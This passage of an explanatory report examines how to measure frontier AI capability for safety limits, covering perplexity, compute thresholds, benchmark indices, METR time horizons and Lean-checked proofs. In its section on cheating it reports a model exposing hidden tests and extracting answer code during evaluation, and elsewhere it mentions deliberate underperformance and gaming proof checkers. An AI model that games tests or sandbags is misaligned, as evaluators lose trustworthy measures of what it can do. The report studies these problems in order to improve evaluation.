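The repair is to divide by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. If b is the average number of bytes per token,

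bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

This gives 0.80 / (4 × 0.693) for OpenAI's model and 0.64 / (3.2 × 0.693) for the rival, both about 0.289. Suleyman suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte for this reason.

The same issue may affect OpenAI's own plot. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer. According to the model card for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, GPT-4o and o4-mini use a newer one, o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the plot may not correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens and therefore a higher loss per token. If the new tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The flat stretch after GPT-4 would then hide some real progress. The switch would not explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

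### What bits per byte leaves unsolved

Correcting for tokenizers doesn't settle which text to use. Researchers often report a single perplexity on one pool of held-out text that mixes many kinds of language. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures fit to each kind separately, because a good fit to one may not extend to the others. Suppose one company's model scores 0.27 bits per byte on code and 0.60 on scientific prose, and another's scores 0.31 and 0.55. The first is ahead on code and the second on prose. A limit based on perplexity on OpenAI's codebase could restrain the first company but not the second, even though the second may be closer to dangerous abilities in biology.

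Companies could also exploit the choice of text. To stay under a limit based on code, a company could leave most code out of pretraining, have its base model scored, and then train it on code. A shared rule would need to specify exactly when a model is measured and treat it as a new base model after any later large-scale training.

Contamination would distort the score in the other direction. If a model had memorised 5% of the test tokens perfectly, a loss of 0.80 would fall to 0.76. That drop equals the gap between the top of Pachocki's "transformative" range and the level at which he places the breakthroughs in mathematics. Private code is less exposed than text on the public web, but it loses that advantage as more companies receive a copy. Writing new test material each year would help if testers could also run the older models on it. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a lower score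 came from a better model or an easier text.

The gain in ability from a given fall in loss depends on the floor, H. If H is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 halves the avoidable error, and Liu's judge needs twice as much text to catch the model. If H is 0.40, the same fall cuts the avoidable error by only a quarter, and the judge needs a third more text. Equal falls in loss therefore don't represent equal gains in ability, and nobody can calculate the difference without knowing H. Successive limits set at even intervals of loss would probably allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

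### Whether abilities arrive at particular values

A limit at 0.68 makes sense only if that value matters. The flat part of OpenAI's plot is the clearest evidence that loss doesn't fully measure ability. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. The best reasoning model's score on it rose from 136.6 in September 2024 (o1-mini) to 150.0 in August 2025 (GPT-5). That is more than 13 points in eleven months, while models without this kind of reasoning were gaining about six points a year. If governments had set a perplexity limit a little below GPT-4's score in 2023, it could have allowed reasoning models far more capable than GPT-4.

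Pachocki answers that GPT-4 could already reason productively at 0.91, and that later training drew the ability out. Perplexity would then mark the point at which an ability becomes possible. But o1-mini appeared eighteen months after GPT-4, and nobody in 2023 could have predicted from the plot how much reasoning would improve.

Mowshowitz questions the link between 0.76 and mathematics. He accepts that the results came when Pachocki says they did, but doubts that the timing shows the lower loss caused them. OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, and any quantity that changes steadily over time will seem to track the abilities that appear in that period. A proper test would give base models with different losses the same post-training and equal time to think, then see which models solved the problems. Another good test would compare two companies' models with nearly the same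 loss. MAI-2 Base and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol are now such a pair, though the companies would have to post-train them in the same way.

Even if loss drives ability, a sudden breakthrough need not mark a special value of loss. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of such proofs. At 99% it will finish about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. A modest, smooth gain in reliability looks like a sudden breakthrough. For proofs ten times as long, the breakthrough would come later, because a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish fewer than 1% of them. The loss at which mathematical ability appeared may therefore depend as much on the problems OpenAI chose as on the model.

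Research on smaller models supports a weaker link than Pachocki's history implies. Skeptric notes that perplexity tracks performance on other tasks in some settings but not all. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) offers one reason. Its researchers compared models trained on different bodies of text, using a measure that ignores grammar, reasoning and even word order:

overlap loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

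Here p(w) is how often a word appears in a benchmark, and q(w) is how often it appears in the training text. The loss is low when the benchmark and the training text use similar words. This crude measure reliably predicted which training text would give the better benchmark score. With the loss held roughly constant, counts of how often the words appeared in training explained some further gains. So low perplexity and high benchmark scores may go together partly because the model has seen a lot of similar text. Comparisons within one company, where the training data changes more gradually, should be less affected by this than comparisons between companies.

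A model that predicts text well can still be wrong about the world. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, the model that best predicts their writing will repeat it too.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the plot is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out data. Random noise from a small sample is unlikely to produce such a long fall, because every model is tested on the same text and a hard passage is hard for all of them. An unrepresentative sample is more worrying. If OpenAI's recent training data contains more code like its own, the newest models would improve more on the snapshot than they did in general. Publishing the same curve for two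 or three other kinds of text would do much to settle the question.

Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at each level, and Pachocki himself stresses that this was not clear beforehand. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same gap. He expects transformative abilities there but does not know which, so almost any new ability would seem to confirm it. He could make the forecast testable by naming tasks now that models should fail at 0.75 and manage at 0.69.

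### The supporters' replies

Supporters take this ignorance as a reason to watch perplexity. A task benchmark can reveal only an ability that somebody thought to test, and Pachocki warns that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones today. Task benchmarks are also useful for only some generations of models. Most modern ones would be uninformative about GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely mastered those that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. A falling loss at least indicates that the base model has changed a great deal and that old test results may no longer apply.

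An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a more modest case in a personal capacity, posting as Tenobrus. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips, only a limit on loss will account for the improvement, whether people or AI systems discovered it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI described a feedback loop that worries the company, in which clever ideas lower the loss and the resulting better models produce more clever ideas. Loss would measure the progress from each cycle, however much of the work people still did.

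Another advantage is that developers watch the loss throughout a pretraining run and can often estimate its final value from smaller runs, so they could stop before passing a limit. They usually can't test a model's hacking or biology skills until the model exists and someone has worked out how to get the best performance from it.

Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around, and urged other companies to publish theirs. Mowshowitz argues that the numbers don't have to be comparable between companies at first, because each company's own trend is already informative. This argument works better for transparency than for a common limit, because a company that has to stop at the limit will want proof that its rivals have stopped at the same point.

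He criticises Anthropic for preferring tests of capability without naming a concrete alternative. He also thinks the company may have had legal reasons for silence, since it had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Su Yang (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* ("OpenAI wants to call a pause again"), reports accusations that OpenAI was using common limits to buy time, and a suggestion that it rename itself ClosedAI. OpenAI's motive is hard to judge from outside. Publishing the figures put it at a disadvantage because, as Pachocki concedes, it helped competitors see where OpenAI stood. But a limit that stopped everyone just beyond the leader's current position would also protect the leader.

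The evidence better supports using perplexity to decide when to examine a model more closely than treating any particular score as the threshold for danger. For example, companies could agree to repeat the full range of safety tests before using a base model for research whenever it beats its predecessor by a set fraction of a bit per byte on several hidden texts. That rule would need a second trigger for gains from post-training, because the first might hardly have fired between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

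## Task benchmarks, time horizons and computing power as measures

A rule based on perplexity would need a companion measure that reflects what happens after pretraining. There are several candidates. Regulators count the computing power used to make a model, researchers score models on sets of tasks, Epoch AI combines many such scores into one index, and METR measures the difficulty of tasks in hours of human work. A measure used to set limits should stay informative through several generations of models, allow fair comparison between companies, and rise as danger rises. Someone outside the company must also be able to verify the result.

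### Counting the operations in a training run

Training consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers, and each multiplication or addition counts as one operation. For every token, the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

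C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights that process each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on ten trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows neither figure can estimate the total from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 35 days, also perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

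The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception.

Computing power has several strengths as a unit. An operation counts the same at every company, there is no maximum score, and a developer can calculate the total before a training run starts. Inspectors can compare the company's figure with its chips and electricity bills. But developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of operations, which led Tenobrus to prefer perplexity. If reaching the same level took only a third as many operations each year as the year before, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would miss it.

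Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% within a year, largely without larger training runs. A rule could also count the computing used in post-training, but it would still leave out the computing a model does while it answers.

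Anthropic's recent progress is a harder test for a limit on computing power. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance with research. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If METR is right, a regulator tracking only the size of training runs would have had no warning that progress had nearly doubled in speed.

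Computing power is still an easy way to decide which developers to examine. Few projects can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold at that level exempts thousands of harmless projects from testing. Computing power is much less useful for telling which of two large models is more dangerous.

### How fast task benchmarks run out

Task benchmarks measure ability more directly, but each one works for only a few years at most. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. Scores then rose slowly to about 90%, and companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Once every leading model is within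 a few points of that ceiling, the benchmark is saturated and the remaining differences may be noise.

Harder tests have lasted even less time. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the most difficult part of its mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. Those corrections can't plausibly account for the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but a 42% error rate would matter a great deal to a company whose model scored just above or below a legal limit.

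Saturation is less of a problem for a single threshold than for a ranking. If 50% on some test marks the dangerous level, it doesn't matter that the test can't distinguish between two models that both score 98%. Saturation is a serious problem for a series of thresholds leading beyond human ability, because each threshold needs a harder test, written and checked before models reach that level. If a test has a useful life of 14 months, one that takes a year to write and correct would be nearly out of date by the time it was ready.

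Faulty tests can also make models look weaker than they are. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model solves one if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct repairs, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a flawless programmer could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembered the original repair could pass a faulty test that rejects other correct repairs. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect memory more than skill. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

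A task benchmark tracks danger better when its tasks resemble real threats. Breaking into a simulated company network does, while solving a mathematics problem doesn't, even if the same general ability helps with both. Outsiders can rerun a public test, but developers can train their models on it. With a private test, the public has to trust whoever holds the questions.

### Combining benchmarks into an index

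The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round saturation by linking old and new benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores climb as capability rises. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. No model needs to take every test, because if some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, Epoch can use their results to estimate how much the tests differ in difficulty. It can then compare models that took only the easy test with models that took only the hard one.

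On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 88%, and one at 160 should score 98%. The next ten points of capability would add less than two percentage points, so the program needs harder tests to measure them. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and only the differences between them are meaningful, so an ECI of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than an ECI of 130.

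The index can therefore last as long as somebody keeps adding harder tests. Comparing companies is more difficult, because OpenAI and Anthropic each maintain their own version. OpenAI's version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The different start dates may explain much of the gap, since Epoch's scores for GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (167, September 2026) also imply about 16 points a year.

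Like an average loss, an index can hide the ability that matters most. A model that becomes much better at designing viruses and slightly worse at everything else could end up with a lower index than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's version may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Infobae adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before publication, saying it could help competitors, so readers can't check the 1.9 figure.

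### Difficulty in hours of human work

Scores of 88% on one test and 40% on another give a layperson little idea of what a model can do. METR addresses this with the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

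METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and relies on expert estimates. It then runs the model six times on every task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

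P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model should succeed at half of two-hour tasks, at 80% of half-hour tasks and at 10% of tasks that take 18 hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds.

The success rate that matters depends on the danger being assessed. Somebody who wants to replace a safety engineer needs a rate close to 99%, while a criminal who can try a hundred targets may be satisfied with 10%. Repeated attempts help less than they would if failures were independent. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

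A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, and METR warns against reading it as the time the model can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times also come from people new to each problem, so an employee who already knows the code might need far less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

Because the tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours, one chart can cover everything from GPT-2 to the models of early 2026. Beyond that, the measurements become unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relies on The Decoder, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. The upper end of the interval is about 6.5 times the lower end, a difference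 of nearly eleven months of progress with horizons doubling about every four months. A 24-hour limit would fall within the interval, so nobody could have determined whether the model had exceeded it.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the time-horizon estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Long tasks are scarce because people must do them first. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000. AI companies could pay for hundreds of such attempts, but as Lee points out, few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take a test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR most often has to guess human times for the longest tasks.

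### Whether the trend is more reliable than the level

METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders have been able to test the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much the results depend on the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less robust. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to almost five months of progress.

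When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for the same models also changed. METR (2026) lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. A treaty that banned models above a four-hour horizon would therefore have to specify which version of the test to use.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Companies could use the trend to forecast roughly when a limit will apply, but the forecast would not confirm that a particular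 model had reached it.

### How cheating changes the result

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score the attempts in which the model cheated.

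| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

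The best way to score cheating depends on what the limit is for. If the worry is that AI will automate research, it is reasonable to count faked results as a failure, because the model has not done the research. But a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some skill at breaking into systems. For a limit on hacking or on escape from human control, METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure would lower a model's score for behavior that is evidence of danger. Testers could report the score with cheating counted as failure and as success, along with a separate count of the exploits.

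METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had the right to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions at their request, but it cautioned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem, because developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. At the highest level of assurance the paper proposes, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do that.

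### Clean tests and messy work

Even a time horizon measured honestly and precisely describes an unusual kind of work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human sample is small and biased. He cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: software scores every task automatically, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. A real cyberattack differs on nearly all of these points, since defenders respond and one careless step can set off an alarm. Success on METR's tasks may therefore overstate what a model could do against an alert opponent.

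METR responded to some of this criticism in November 2026 with new evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks with checkable answers continued exponentially. A horizon based only on those tasks would not have shown the models' weakness in judgement, and good judgement is probably among the last things that full recursive self-improvement would require.

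OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal records to estimate that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam calculates from such records that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. METR has estimated that people who know the work can be up to ten times faster than newcomers, and correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to about three- or fourfold. Naam also argues that the gap is widening.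 This is harder to assess because staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

For a safety limit, overstating ability is usually less harmful than understating it, because restrictions then come too early rather than too late. But companies will resist a measure that stops them at a "40-hour" horizon while their agents still fail at half-hour jobs. Tracking success on a fixed sample of real internal tasks alongside the test would give both sides better evidence.

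### Why a score is a lower bound

A benchmark score is a lower bound on what a model could do on the same tasks with better elicitation, provided testers have excluded memorised answers and cheating, which can inflate the score. A model that failed a task might have succeeded with different prompts, different tools or more computing power.

The software used to run a model on a benchmark can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. A limit at 80% would have stopped the model only under the second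 set-up.

ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare companies, because every model gets the same software. The 99.9% score is more relevant for judging danger, since OpenAI's staff and any capable attacker will use whatever works best. A shared rule needs to rank companies on a common set-up but apply the limit to the best score anyone can obtain.

Testers can't be sure they have found the best set-up for a model. METR tunes its agent software on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, and a full evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. After release, thousands of users may spend months discovering better methods. Testers can allow for this with a margin. If later improvements in tools typically double a model's time horizon, and 40 hours is the dangerous level, restrictions should begin when the measured horizon reaches 20 hours. The margin would have to be larger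 for a model that might be underperforming on purpose.

The way a developer's staff use its models suggests a minimum standard for elicitation. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, iXBT reports. The heaviest users, the top tenth, each used about $23,000 or more of computing a day at list prices, according to OpenAI. A test that gives one agent a small budget measures a weaker system than the one those researchers already use. If a company's staff run sixteen agents on a problem for a week, the official test should do the same before anyone accepts a score below the limit.

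## Testing systems that outperform their testers

Running a test with the tools and budget of a company's own staff helps only if someone can tell whether the model succeeded. Judging success used to be easy because the people who wrote the questions were better at answering them than the models were. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* lists "expert human superiority" as a feature of the traditional benchmark, along with text-only questions, easy grading and short tasks, and calls this combination obsolete.

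Once AI systems outperform people, human performance no longer works as a baseline. If people can do every task in a set, a perfect score is possible, and a model that scores 60% has failed at 40% of the tasks. When the set includes tasks nobody can do, some of them may be impossible, so the highest achievable score is unknown. A task that no person has completed also can't be measured in hours of human work. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who still uses a human scale, thinks AI rose within 2026 from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician, and then to that of a top researcher. That scale has no higher level to compare the next model with.

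Testers next lose the answer key, so experts have to mark the work itself. In the second round of a project called First Proof, 30 referees read 39 proofs by four AI systems, with two or three referees for each proof. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the organisers would have to repeat this effort for every new system. Even First Proof used problems that mathematicians had already solved privately.

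Testers also lose the ability to foresee which tasks matter. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of the questions an unreleased OpenAI model answered in October were very specific or went against expert opinion. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not comment.

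Benchmark scores in different subjects tend to rise together, so results on familiar tasks might help predict performance on unfamiliar ones. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the pattern. Models may have a general factor, like IQ in people, which would support such predictions. Or companies may work on every popular subject at once, in which case the scores would reveal little about a subject that nobody has thought to test. Epoch leaves the question open. It also warns that tests before release cannot set an upper limit on the abilities of a model that learns through practice afterwards. To watch for such learning, Epoch has models play a long board game repeatedly, and so far they have improved little, if at all.

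### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers, such as mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean, are much easier to check than to find. A person or program writes a statement in Lean, a model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This checking takes no mathematical talent, so the kernel can check proofs from a model that is far better at mathematics than any mathematician.

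The model may still try to cheat, for instance by changing a definition to make the statement trivial or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. Epoch's benchmark of open problems uses a checker called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if the statement and all its definitions match the official copy and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. People still have to trust Lean's kernel, Comparator and the translation of the original problem into Lean.

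Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than producing the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model can therefore solve a problem and still fail a test that requires a Lean proof.

A Lean check also certifies the theorem and not the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial

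p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean version passed could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

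They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, and its closest match in Lean needs five. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, they don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. But supervising a model by reading its explanations requires those explanations to be correct, and the Lean check doesn't establish that.

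Some dangerous abilities outside mathematics can also be checked mechanically. If a model has to steal a hidden file from a simulated network, testers can tell whether it got the file even if they don't understand how. A plan to train a safe successor has no comparable check, and a mistake in it might not show for years.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Formal checking lets testers set problems that nobody has solved. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

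| Who tried | Conditions | Conjectures resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | One attempt each, $300 | 0 of 68 for each model |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | One attempt each, $300 | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | All of Epoch's attempts, some with larger budgets | 5 of 68 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | No limit | 17 of 68 |

With one attempt per conjecture, a difference of two conjectures could easily be luck. Repeated attempts make luck less likely, since Astra resolved one of the two in all six attempts and the other in all four. Astra was less consistent on others, proving two further conjectures in only one attempt out of three. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

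A budget in dollars also ties the score to prices. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost up to $572. Astra disproved a third conjecture, but the actual cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score. If OpenAI cut its prices by a third, that result would count, even though the model would be the same.

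Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that the 17 conjectures resolved by late October include many from OpenAI's release of proofs that month. Solutions will eventually enter the training data of later models. Epoch can then compare models on the conjectures that remain, but the set shrinks as they are solved, possibly several at a time. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. One new idea about those sets could conceivably settle all seven and lift a score from 3% to 13%, though Adamczewski and Bloom would find that surprising.

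Even problems listed as "open" need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

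### What happened when 722 papers arrived at once

OpenAI's October release is an example of an AI system producing results faster than people can check them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

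Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

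By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each group has one main result, roughly 216 still needed human readers to check them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The papers are hard to read even for specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems says that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Assigning two referees to each manuscript would require 1,444 reports for this one batch from one model.

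Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can see that the model is remarkable but can't work out how often it succeeds or on which kinds of problems.

### Contests between models

Games require neither a human baseline nor an answer key. Two models play, the rules decide who won, and the results determine each player's rating. In the Elo system, which originated in chess, player A's expected share of the points against player B is

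E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a player's rating. A lead of 200 points gives an expected share of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Chess programs have been too strong for any person for many years, and they still get useful ratings by playing one another. The scale has no maximum, and each difference corresponds to a rate of winning.

A rating describes only how a player compares with its opponents. If every company's models improve equally fast, the ratings can stay the same. Organisers could keep old models as fixed opponents, but these become useless once new models beat them every time. Organisers would then have to compare distant generations through a chain of intermediate ones, and errors would build up with each step.

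A high rating can also hide a serious weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally outplays professionals. He used a tactic that another program had discovered by searching for flaws in KataGo.

The most useful contest for setting a safety limit would probably set AI attackers against AI defenders on a simulated network. The results would indicate whether attackers were gaining an advantage over defenders, which matters more than how either compares with a person.

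### Weaker judges with AI help

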